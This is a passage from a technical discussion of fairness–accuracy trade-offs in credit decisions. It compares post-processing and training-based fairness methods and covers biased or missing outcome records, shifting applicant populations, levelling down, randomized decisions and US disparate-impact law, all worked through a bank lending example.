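The theorem of Hardt and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They proved that post-processing the Bayes-optimal score gives the best possible equalized odds rule, and that a score close to it gives a rule close to the best. This is because the Bayes-optimal score contains everything the features reveal about the outcome. Given any rule that uses an applicant's features, we can instead apply it to the features of a random person with the same score and group. Once the score and group are fixed, the features carry no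 further information about who repays, so the resulting decisions have the same accuracy and the same error rates in each group. These decisions depend only on the score and group, so a post-processing rule can produce them.

In the lender's case, this argument fails for the yes-or-no answers. Everyone in group A received a yes, but those with a steady job repay 97% of the time and those without one 69% of the time. The full score keeps this difference, which the yes-or-no answer loses. If the lender uses all four probabilities and sets a cut-off of 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B, it accepts exactly the people with steady jobs and reaches the 80%.

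Their bound on the loss from an imperfect score also holds here. It is $2\sqrt2$ times the largest difference in distribution between that score and the Bayes-optimal score. This difference is 1 for the yes-or-no answers and 0.8 for the score based on the group alone, so the bounds are about 2.8 and 2.3. A rule cannot lose more than 1, so these bounds would hold whatever the loss was.

The example also shows a weakness in choosing a model by its accuracy, as Cruz and Hardt did. The table compares four outputs the lender might have. Squared error is the average squared difference between the output and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0.

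| Output | Accuracy after unprocessing | Squared error | Accuracy under equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 90% | 0.100 | 50% |
| Score from the group alone | 90% | 0.090 | 50% |
| Score from the job alone | 90% | 0.160 | 80% |
| Score from both | 90% | 0.075 | 80% |

All four scores have the same accuracy before post-processing, so a lender choosing by accuracy would have to pick arbitrarily, and two of the four would leave it with a useless rule. The score with the lowest squared error uses both features and is a safe choice. But a lower squared error is not always better for fairness, because the guarantee applies only when the error is near the optimum. The score based on the job alone has the highest error and still reaches 80%.

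*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) stresses that the theorem's assumption is strong, because it requires the Bayes-optimal score, which nobody can learn exactly from a finite sample. How close real scores come to it is an empirical question. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting on large tables comes close, which would explain why they found no counterexample among 11,000 models.

### Comparisons on images and text

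Post-processing did less well in a study by Taufiq and colleagues that included images and text. They used their interval for the best achievable curve to judge seven other methods on their four datasets. They counted a method as sub-optimal if its gap was above the upper limit at its accuracy, because another network does demonstrably better. In the first column of figures, they treat each method's measured accuracy and gap as exact. In the second, they count a method as sub-optimal only if its gap remains above the limit after they allow for sampling error in the method's own results.

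| Method | Sub-optimal points | After allowing for the method's own error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
| Post-processing (RTO) | 35% | 23% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% | 25% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 11% |
| Kernel density penalty | 3% | 0% |
| Separately trained networks | 2% | 2% |

Adversarial training adds a second network that learns to predict the group, and penalises the first network when the second predicts it well. Reductions methods include exponentiated gradient. RTO, the only post-processing method compared here, adjusts the output of one trained classifier.

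In the first column, post-processing falls between adversarial training and reductions, but the differences are uncertain because the reported margins are 5 points for RTO, 7 for adversarial training and 10 for reductions. In the second column, the three methods are within 5 points of one another, with margins of 4 to 8. The penalty methods with few sub-optimal points are better evidence that training can outperform post-processing. The separately trained networks were expected to do well because they minimise the same loss as the network that set the limit.

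The figures also vary by dataset. For equalized odds on Adult, with bootstrap intervals, 60% of RTO's points were sub-optimal, compared with 93% for reductions. The figures were 15% and 30% for equalized odds on the COMPAS reoffending data, and 67% and 87% for demographic parity on Adult. Post-processing did better than reductions on all three of these tabular curves, so the better average for reductions probably comes from the other nine curves, six of which are for images and text. This fits Cruz and Hardt's explanation, since small image and text networks may produce scores that are further from the true probabilities.

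The studies by Taufiq and colleagues and by Cruz and Hardt do not directly contradict each other. Taufiq and colleagues post-processed one base classifier, whereas Cruz and Hardt post-processed the most accurate of 1,000. A weak base classifier would produce sub-optimal trade-offs even with perfect thresholds.

Recent results on images show that retraining a small part of the network can help. Chai and colleagues freeze a trained network except for its last layer. They reduce the network's internal representation of each person to two numbers, add a group indicator, and choose new weights and a separate constant for each group to maximise accuracy minus a fairness penalty. Changing only the constants is equivalent to setting group-specific thresholds. Changing the weights can also change how people rank within a group, which thresholds cannot do. On Adult, COMPAS and a set of celebrity photographs,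 the method did as well as or better than four post-processing methods. The extra freedom cannot hurt on the data used for retraining, but whether it helps on new people depends on having enough retraining data.

### Training features for later post-processing

Sakata and Fukuchi combine the two approaches. Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), trains one network so that post-processing it for demographic parity gives a good rule at every permitted gap.

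It relies on a simple decomposition of accuracy. Start from the rule with no gap, and relax the limit to $\delta$. Each group's threshold moves back towards 0.5, and the decisions that change are those of the people whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one. Each reversal gains $|2s-1|$ of a correct decision, so

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\delta) = \mathrm{Acc}(0) + E\left[\,|2S-1|\;\mathbf 1\{S \text{ lies between the two thresholds of the person's group}\}\right].$$

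Relaxing the parity limit improves accuracy more when the people whose decisions change have scores close to the parity threshold, because those scores are further from 0.5. At the bank, relaxing the limit from 0 to 15 points restores loans to 90 people in group A who score 0.6, with a gain of 0.2 each. If they scored 0.65, the gain would be 0.3 each.

GFB therefore transforms the features so that scores gather near each group's parity threshold. A second term in the training objective keeps the predictions accurate, which is necessary because the decomposition covers only the accuracy gained by relaxing the permitted gap. A network could have a steep curve and still be less accurate at every permitted gap if its accuracy at parity fell. After training, FairBayes, the plug-in rule, sets the thresholds, and the permitted gap can be changed without retraining.

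The table compares GFB with ordinary FairBayes, with the YOTO network that Taufiq and colleagues used, and with EPO and FairBiNN, two in-processing methods that need a new model for each point. It gives each method's hypervolume, which is the area of the plot that the method's points dominate, averaged over five runs. A larger hypervolume is better.

| Data | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
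|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA photographs | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace photographs | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 |

GFB improved on ordinary post-processing on every dataset. On CelebA the improvement was 0.094, several times the variation between runs. On Adult it was only 0.016, with standard deviations of about 0.04, so it could be chance. A small improvement would be expected if the scores on Adult are already good. The in-processing methods did best on UTKFace and COMPAS, but ordinary FairBayes beat both in-processing methods on Adult.

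A second measure is the area that a method's poor points leave uncovered, where smaller is better. GFB was best on all four datasets, and FairBayes beat EPO, FairBiNN and YOTO on all four, though only narrowly on UTKFace. In-processing methods sometimes reached excellent points but produced bad ones at some settings, which is a practical disadvantage for a bank that can train only a few models.

YOTO came last on all four datasets by hypervolume, although Taufiq and colleagues had found it at least as good as most of its competitors. Sakata and Fukuchi note that such a network may need to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones, so network size may explain the difference. Either way, a method's rank in a published comparison depends partly on who implemented it. GFB handles only two groups and two outcomes and does not yet cover equalized odds.

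Combining fairness training with post-processing does not always help. Zhang and colleagues trained models with a fairness penalty until the equalized odds gap fell to a set level, between 0.10 and 0.20, and then post-processed them. On income data and on ENEM, a dataset of Brazilian school examination results, the combination often did no better than one method alone. They attribute this to the fact that post-processing cannot correct bias in the model's internal representation. One method may also have already been close to the best trade-off curve for that data, leaving the other little room to improve on it.

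### Methods that adjust a model but see the features

Some recent methods leave the trained model unchanged but are not limited by its scores. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, describe one called FRAPPÉ, which adds a correction to the model's output based on the person's features. The correction is fitted to reduce a fairness penalty while keeping predictions close to the original ones. Zhao and Ng's own method takes a weighted average of the original model and a simpler one, with weights that can vary with the features. Neither method needs to know the person's group at decision time.

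Such a rule can do things that thresholds cannot. In the lender's example, the yes-or-no output is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. If the correction may also use the group, adding 1 for a steady job and subtracting 1 for being in group A turns the output into the rule with 80% accuracy. That rule agrees with the original decisions for 74% of applicants, whereas accepting or refusing everyone would agree for only 50%. These methods therefore belong between post-processing and retraining, and a curve drawn with them is not the curve of a fixed predictor.

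For language models used as classifiers, limited access to the model often restricts the choice of fairness method. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* reports that researchers have mostly applied fairness training to small open models such as BERT and GPT-2, because fine-tuning is expensive and requires the model's weights or internal representations. A firm that rents a closed model has neither, but it can still collect the model's predictions and post-process them. The study also runs in-processing methods within its framework for closed models, but these can improve only what the firm builds around the language model.

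### What decides a given case

How well post-processing compares with other methods depends mostly on the quality of the scores. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, no other method using the same information can do much better. This holds for demographic parity as well as equalized odds, because the argument of Hardt and colleagues covers every fairness measure that depends only on outcomes, groups and decisions. A well-tuned gradient boosting model trained on a large table probably meets this condition. A model that is trained on a small dataset, is heavily restricted or outputs only yes or no may not. In those cases a bank should first try to get better scores by adding features, keeping the probabilities or training a stronger model, since this raises accuracy at every size of fairness gap.

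The choice of method also depends on whether the decision rule can use group membership. The evidence from Cruz and Hardt concerns rules that use it. Without it, post-processing relies on a model that predicts the group, and errors in that model can make it perform worse than a method that needs no such prediction. A bank that expects to change its permitted gap has another reason to prefer post-processing, because solving the linear program takes seconds, while in-processing usually requires training a new model.

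The bank can also test the methods on its own data. It should train ordinary and fairness-constrained models with the same features and similar effort, and post-process the one with the lowest squared error on a tuning sample. It should then compare the resulting rule with the constrained models' own decisions at the same gap and on the same test applicants. If two rules disagree about 5% of applicants and differ by half a point in accuracy, the bank needs about 8,000 test applicants before the difference is twice its standard error. With fewer, it often won't be able to tell which method is more accurate, so the cheaper one is the sensible choice.

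## Reading the curve and choosing a point on it

The height of each point on the curve depends on recorded outcomes. Before choosing a point, the bank should check whether the records are correct, whom they leave out, and whether they still describe the people who apply.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Suppose the bank sends late payers in group B to debt collectors sooner than late payers in group A, and so records one in five of group B's repayers as defaulters. The model learns from these records, so every score in group B is 20% too low. People in group B who score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 actually repay with probabilities 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

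| Rule | Gap | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 30 points | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Also accept everyone in group B who scores 0.4 | 15 points | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Also refuse 90 people in group A who score 0.6 | 0 | 67.0% | 68.5% |

Closing the first 15 points of the gap does not change true accuracy, because the 60 new borrowers are as likely to repay as to default. Measured accuracy still falls by 1.2 points. Full parity lowers true accuracy by 1.8 points, not the measured 3.0. A new test sample would not reveal the error, because its records have the same fault.

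A fairness constraint can raise accuracy on true outcomes. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for a simple model of biased records. Suppose a quarter of a lender's applicants are from group B. In both groups, half of the applications are strong and half are weak, and 80% of strong applicants repay, compared with 20% of weak ones. The lender records 40% of group B's repayers as defaulters, so strong applicants in group B seem to repay only 48% of the time. The most accurate rule on these records therefore refuses everyone in group B.

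| Rule | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint: refuse everyone in group B | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity: accept strong applicants in both groups | 77.0% | 80.0% |

Equal opportunity lowers accuracy by half a point on the recorded labels but raises it by 7.5 points on the true ones. The constraint works because the lender mislabels some of group B's repayers at random. Strong applicants therefore make up 80% of the recorded repayers in both groups, and the right rule has equal true positive rates even on the wrong records. Under the constraint, refusing everyone in group B would require refusing everyone in group A too, which is far less accurate.

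Blum and Stangl also allow for people who are missing from the data. Let $r$ be group B's share of applicants and $\eta$ the probability that an outcome differs from the one the application predicts (0.2 in the example). Let $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ be the shares of group B's repayers and defaulters who appear in the data, and $\nu$ the share of those repayers whom the lender records as defaulters. Equal opportunity recovers the most accurate rule if

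$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_-\right] > 0,$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\beta_- - \eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\right] > 0.$$

If the first inequality fails, the best constrained rule on the records refuses everyone. If the second fails, it accepts everyone. In the example, the two values are 0.44 and 0.64. When group B makes up at most a quarter of applicants, both inequalities hold for any $\eta$ below 1/3, however severe the bias. But if group B made up half of the applicants and only 60% of outcomes matched the application, the same mislabelling would lower the first value to −0.04.

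Other fairness constraints are less reliable. Equalized odds fails in the example because the strong applicants in group B whom the lender wrongly recorded as defaulters look like false positives. The right rule has a recorded false positive rate of 37% in group B and 20% in group A, so the constraint excludes it. Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data. If half of each group deserves a loan but half of group B's good applicants never reach the data, the right rule accepts 50% of the recorded members of group A and 33% of those of group B. Wrong labels don't change who is in the data, and in the example above demographic parity selects the same rule as equal opportunity, although Blum and Stangl reject it for mislabelling too.

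Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, and that they still guarantee recovery when $\eta$ is only an upper limit on each person's noise. Their proof also explains why post-processing suits this problem. If $s$ is the true probability for someone in group B, the records give

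$$\tilde s = \frac{(1-\nu)\,s}{(1-c)\,s + c}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+}.$$

This increases with $s$, so the bias doesn't change the ranking within group B, and a different threshold can correct for it. For populations without a clear divide between strong and weak applicants, the analysis lets the rule abstain on people whose outcome is hard to predict. If that abstaining rule satisfies equal opportunity, the constrained rule trained on biased records makes the same decisions as the abstaining rule for everyone else.

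The results depend on Blum and Stangl's assumption that both groups truly have the same outcome rate, which the records cannot confirm. They defend this assumption for cases such as alleged crimes that are about equally common across groups but lead to very different arrest rates. If the lender's records were accurate, strong applicants in group B really would repay only 48% of the time, and equal opportunity would lower accuracy by half a point. The lender needs outside evidence to tell whether its records are accurate. For example, staff who don't know the borrowers' groups could review a sample of recorded defaults.

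Simulations support the general point but don't establish how often it applies. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes work by Wick and colleagues, who simulated fair labels for a test set and found that fairness and accuracy then rose together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative lowered the group's true positive rate and harmed fairness considerably more than removing members of the group from the training data.

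### Outcomes seen only for accepted applicants

A lender normally learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose the bank has outcomes for the 480 people it accepted and none for the 520 it refused. If 326 of its acceptances were right, its accuracy on all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 32.6% to 84.6%, because any number of its refusals could have been right.

Comparing rules is sometimes easier. The bank can measure the 1.8-point loss in accuracy from refusing 90 people in group A who score 0.6, because it has seen their outcomes. It hasn't seen outcomes for the 60 people in group B who score 0.4, so lending to them could change accuracy by anything from −6 to +6 points. The bank therefore has much better evidence about the effect of closing the gap through refusals in group A than through loans in group B, which may push it towards refusals.

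Liu and colleagues work out what the data can still show when nothing is known about why some outcomes are missing. They consider rules that don't use group membership, and judge them by each group's error rate and the gap in acceptance rates. They ask whether an existing rule could be on the frontier for some possible values of the missing outcomes. They need to check only the case in which the existing rule was right about everyone whose outcome is missing. That case favours the existing rule most, so any alternative that beats it there beats it in every other case.

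For example, suppose a rule refuses all applicants of a certain type. Loan officers accepted 60 of the last 100 such applicants, and 55 of those 60 repaid. Even if the other 40 would all have defaulted, refusing all 100 would have been correct for 45 of them, and accepting all 100 would have been correct for 55. When there is enough evidence of this kind in both groups, Liu and colleagues construct a single alternative rule that lowers both groups' error rates, whatever the missing outcomes are, without widening the gap. No other alternative that is at least as fair guarantees a larger improvement.

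An existing rule that passes the check may or may not be on the frontier. Liu and colleagues also describe every point that could be on the frontier, but different points may require different assumptions about the missing outcomes, so the true frontier can't simply be read off from them. Their result requires data that include both repayers and defaulters among applicants of every type, which a bank that has always refused everyone below a cut-off doesn't have. Liu and colleagues are still developing the statistical test for data with missing outcomes, so for now the result describes what a very large dataset would show.

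The analyst can identify the whole frontier under a stronger assumption. Among applicants with the same recorded features, the past decision to lend must have been unrelated to group membership and to whether the person would repay, and every type of applicant must have had some chance of a loan. The analyst can then weight each observed outcome by one over that chance. If the bank lent to one in four applicants of some type, each borrower of that type counts as four applicants. Liu and colleagues provide an estimator and a test under these conditions. The assumption fails when loan officers act on something they didn't record, such as an impression from an interview.

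The bank can make the assumption true by lending to a few people at random. If it accepts one in ten of the 520 people it would otherwise refuse, about 15 of the 52 will repay, and accuracy will fall by 2.3 points while the experiment lasts. Very few of the 52 will be in group B and score 0.4, so the bank should sample such people more heavily if it is considering lending to them.

### When the applicants change

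A point on the curve is the best choice only for the population that produced the curve. Suppose that after the bank adopts its parity rule, group B's repayment rate rises from 37% to 50%, while the score distributions of its repayers and defaulters stay the same. The rule accepts 70.3% of group B's repayers and 30.2% of its defaulters, so it accepts 50.2% of the group, compared with 45% of group A. Acceptance rates now differ by 5.2 points, in the opposite direction from the gap the rule removed, although the equalized odds gap has not changed.

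The scores are now wrong too, because people in group B who score 0.4 repay 53% of the time. The rule is no longer on the curve, because the bank could close the gap and raise accuracy by 0.6 points by restoring loans to 31 of the people it refused in group A.

A change in the groups' sizes can also change which decisions the bank should reverse first. The accuracy lost per point of gap closed is proportional to the share of applicants in the group whose decisions are reversed. If group B grows to more than half of the applicants, refusing people in group A who score 0.6 loses less accuracy than lending to people in group B who score 0.4, so the curve starts with refusals.

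The rule may cause some of the change. Someone who becomes creditworthy raises their chance of a loan from their group's false positive rate to its true positive rate. This gain is 34.6 percentage points in group A and 38.2 in group B under the current rule, and 31.0 and 40.1 under parity. A decision-maker could use these incentives deliberately, adjusting the consequences of a decision until both groups behave similarly. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* shows that this can mean attaching different consequences to the same decision in different groups, which is another kind of unequal treatment.

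The bank should therefore regularly retune its thresholds on recent applicants. It should also record whether it chose a limit on the gap or a value of $\lambda$, because the two can lead to different rules once the curve has moved.

### λ as an exchange rate

Among 1,000 applicants, one percentage point of accuracy is ten correct decisions. Closing the first 15 points of the gap requires 60 new loans in group B, of which 24 will be repaid and 36 will not, so the bank loses a net 12 correct decisions. Closing the last 15 points requires refusing 90 people in group A, of whom 54 would have repaid and 36 would have defaulted, so the bank loses another 18.

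The price of parity, $\lambda$, is the number of correct decisions given up per point of gap removed. It is 0.8 for each of the first 15 points and 1.2 for each of the last 15. Any $\lambda$ between these values selects the rule with a gap of 15, so the bank doesn't need to decide exactly what a point of gap is worth. On a smooth curve, every value of $\lambda$ picks a different point, so the choice is more sensitive to $\lambda$.

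Using a single exchange rate also involves two implicit judgements. The first is that cutting the gap from 30 points to 29 is worth as much as cutting it from 1 to 0, though a bank may care much more about large gaps than small ones. The second, which follows from measuring the rate in accuracy, is that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The bank should look at the numbers behind each step before it accepts the rate.

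### Levelling down

The 90 refusals in group A help nobody in group B, where the acceptance rate stays at 45%. The philosopher Derek Parfit coined the name "levelling-down objection" for the complaint that, under strict equality, such a change is an improvement in at least one respect. The objection is strong here because 54 people who would have repaid lose their loans only to make the two acceptance rates match.

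One reply is that refusals sometimes help others. If the bank has money for only 480 loans, it can reach parity by accepting 48% of each group, which moves 72 loans from group A to group B. Another reply is that relative position can matter. If both groups are bidding for the same houses, more credit for group A can raise the prices that group B has to pay. The bank would need evidence of this effect, and the argument is weak for car loans, for example.

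The bank can also rule out levelling down by requiring that no group's acceptance rate falls below its current level. It then closes the last 15 points of the gap by lending to 60 people in group B who score 0.2.

| Way of reaching parity | Each group accepted | Accuracy | Change for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 90 people in group A | 45% | 67.0% | 60 more loans, 24 repaid |
| Keep the total at 480 loans | 48% | 66.6% | 72 more loans, about 26 repaid |
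| Only add loans | 60% | 65.2% | 120 more loans, 36 repaid |

If the bank may only add loans, the accuracy lost per point of gap closed over the last stretch doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. A bank willing to lose up to 0.15 per point would therefore go to parity under the ordinary curve but stop at a gap of 15 points under this restriction. Adding loans can also harm borrowers, because 48 of the last 60 would default. If default does them serious harm, the bank should stop at 15 points.

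The bank could also replace the gap with a measure that the 90 refusals would not improve, such as the position of the worst-off group. Wilms and Heitz also include giving extra weight to gains for a disadvantaged group and bringing every group up to a minimum level. If the bank wants to accept at least 40% of each group, for example, it makes 40 more loans in group B, and accuracy falls only to 69.2%.

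Better data can reduce the conflict between accuracy and fairness without refusing anyone. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites work that improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data.

### Deciding by lottery

The bank picks the 90 people by chance, because the model gives it no way to distinguish among the 210 members of group A who score 0.6. Applicants with the same score and group then get different decisions, and the bank can't point to anything about a refused applicant that explains the difference. This is awkward for American lenders, which must give refused applicants specific reasons.

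The main reply is that the lottery gives everyone in the same position the same chance. Refusing all 210 would lower accuracy further and create a gap in the other direction. Choosing among them by an irrelevant detail would be just as arbitrary but less honest. A strict cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary for people just below it, since a slightly different training sample might have put them above it.

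A finer score usually removes the need for a lottery. Liu and colleagues prove that when almost nobody is exactly at the point of indifference between acceptance and refusal, no rule that uses a lottery is on the boundary of the achievable set. Their result covers one fairness gap at a time, so exact equalized odds may still require a lottery. The bank could also avoid a lottery by choosing the corner of its curve where the gap is 15 points.

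If the bank does randomize, it should draw only once for each person. Each of the 210 has a 4/7 chance of a loan, but if the bank drew again for every new application, someone who applied twice would have an 82% chance. Applicants who know to reapply would then do better than those who don't.

### Gains and losses within a group

The gap compares averages, so it doesn't show which members of a group gain. Under parity, all 60 new borrowers in group B score 0.4, and 24 of them will repay. The 220 members who score 0.2 gain nothing, although 44 of them would repay, and those 44 are the repayers the model underrates most.

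The gains can also go mainly to one part of the group. Suppose group B consists of 200 men and 200 women, and the current rule accepts 45% of the men and 15% of the women. If 50 of the 60 people who score 0.4 are men, the new rule accepts 70% of the men and 20% of the women. Group B's overall acceptance rate is then 45%, the same as group A's, but the rate for women in group B is 25 percentage points lower.

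Some rules are worse because they favour people with lower scores over people with higher scores in the same group, as the medical and postcode examples showed. Wilms and Heitz note that researchers call this "cherry-picking" or within-group unfairness. The bank should check for it by counting the changed decisions at each score in each group.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

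American employment law includes a test that looks like a question about the curve. An employer whose selection procedure has a disparate impact must show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the procedure is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect.

Suppose the bank used a cut-off of 0.8 for everyone, which leaves a gap of 15 points. No rule based on the score alone is more accurate at that gap, but the best rules that also use the postcode or group membership are more accurate. A plaintiff who proposed separate cut-offs for each group would face legal limits on such cut-offs, and one who relied on the postcode would have to explain why it is not a stand-in for group membership. The bank's rule should therefore be compared with the curve for rules the bank could lawfully adopt.

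A curve can prove that an alternative exists if it includes one lawful rule that outperforms the firm's rule on people whose data weren't used to choose it, by more than sampling noise. If the curve is drawn from the firm's own model, it can't rule out a better alternative, because another model or feature might do better. Wilms and Heitz propose an outer bound that needs only the distribution of true outcome probabilities in each group. If a firm's rule is close to this bound, no technique can improve on it much using the same information. But the bound depends on accurate probabilities, and coarse scores make it too low.

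Firms also have legitimate goals besides accuracy. An alternative may be slower, harder to explain, or require data that applicants dislike giving. The curve doesn't show these factors, so a court has to weigh them separately.

The duty to search has weakened in American federal policy in 2026, mostly in lending. In the rule that removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, the CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no wording about effects and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether that statute covers disparate impact. The earlier regulation was based on congressional committee reports, in one of which the committee told courts and agencies to use employment cases as a guide. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. The Federal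 Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Disparate-impact claims still apply to mortgages, because the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its regulations on these claims, which would leave the standards to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) therefore predicts that the new credit rule will matter most for credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some small-business loans.

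State law can still require the search. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The bank example shows why lenders worry about this, since the most accurate way to narrow the gap uses group membership and the next best way uses something that predicts it.

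### What a report of a curve should state

To judge a point on a curve, a reader needs more than its two coordinates. This table lists what a report should include, with the bank's entries for the rule with a 15-point gap.

| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and rule | Existing scores, unchanged. Cut-off of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, accepting scores at or above it. No lottery. |
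| Information used | Score and group membership, with the legal basis for using the group. Without it, a rule using score and postcode reaches 67.5% at the same gap. |
| People | 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, none of them used for training or tuning, with the dates they applied. |
| Group membership | Recorded for everyone. If the bank guessed it, the method and its error rate. |
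| Outcome | Repayment in full, known here for everyone. A real bank should give the number of refused applicants, how it estimated their outcomes, and any reason to doubt the records. |
| Accuracy | 68.8%, with a 95% interval from 65.9% to 71.7%. Both kinds of mistake count equally. |
| Disparity | Difference in acceptance rates of 15.0 points, with a 95% interval from 8.7 to 21.3. |
| Other gaps | 5.7 points for equal opportunity and 11.1 for equalized odds. |
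| Price of parity | 0.08 points of accuracy per point of gap up to here, and 0.12 beyond. |
| Decisions changed | 60 people in group B gain a loan, of whom 24 will repay. Nobody loses one. |
| Smaller groups | Acceptance rates for men and women in each group, with the number of people behind each rate. |
| Choice and review | Who chose the point, what value they put on a point of gap, and when the bank will retune the cut-offs. |
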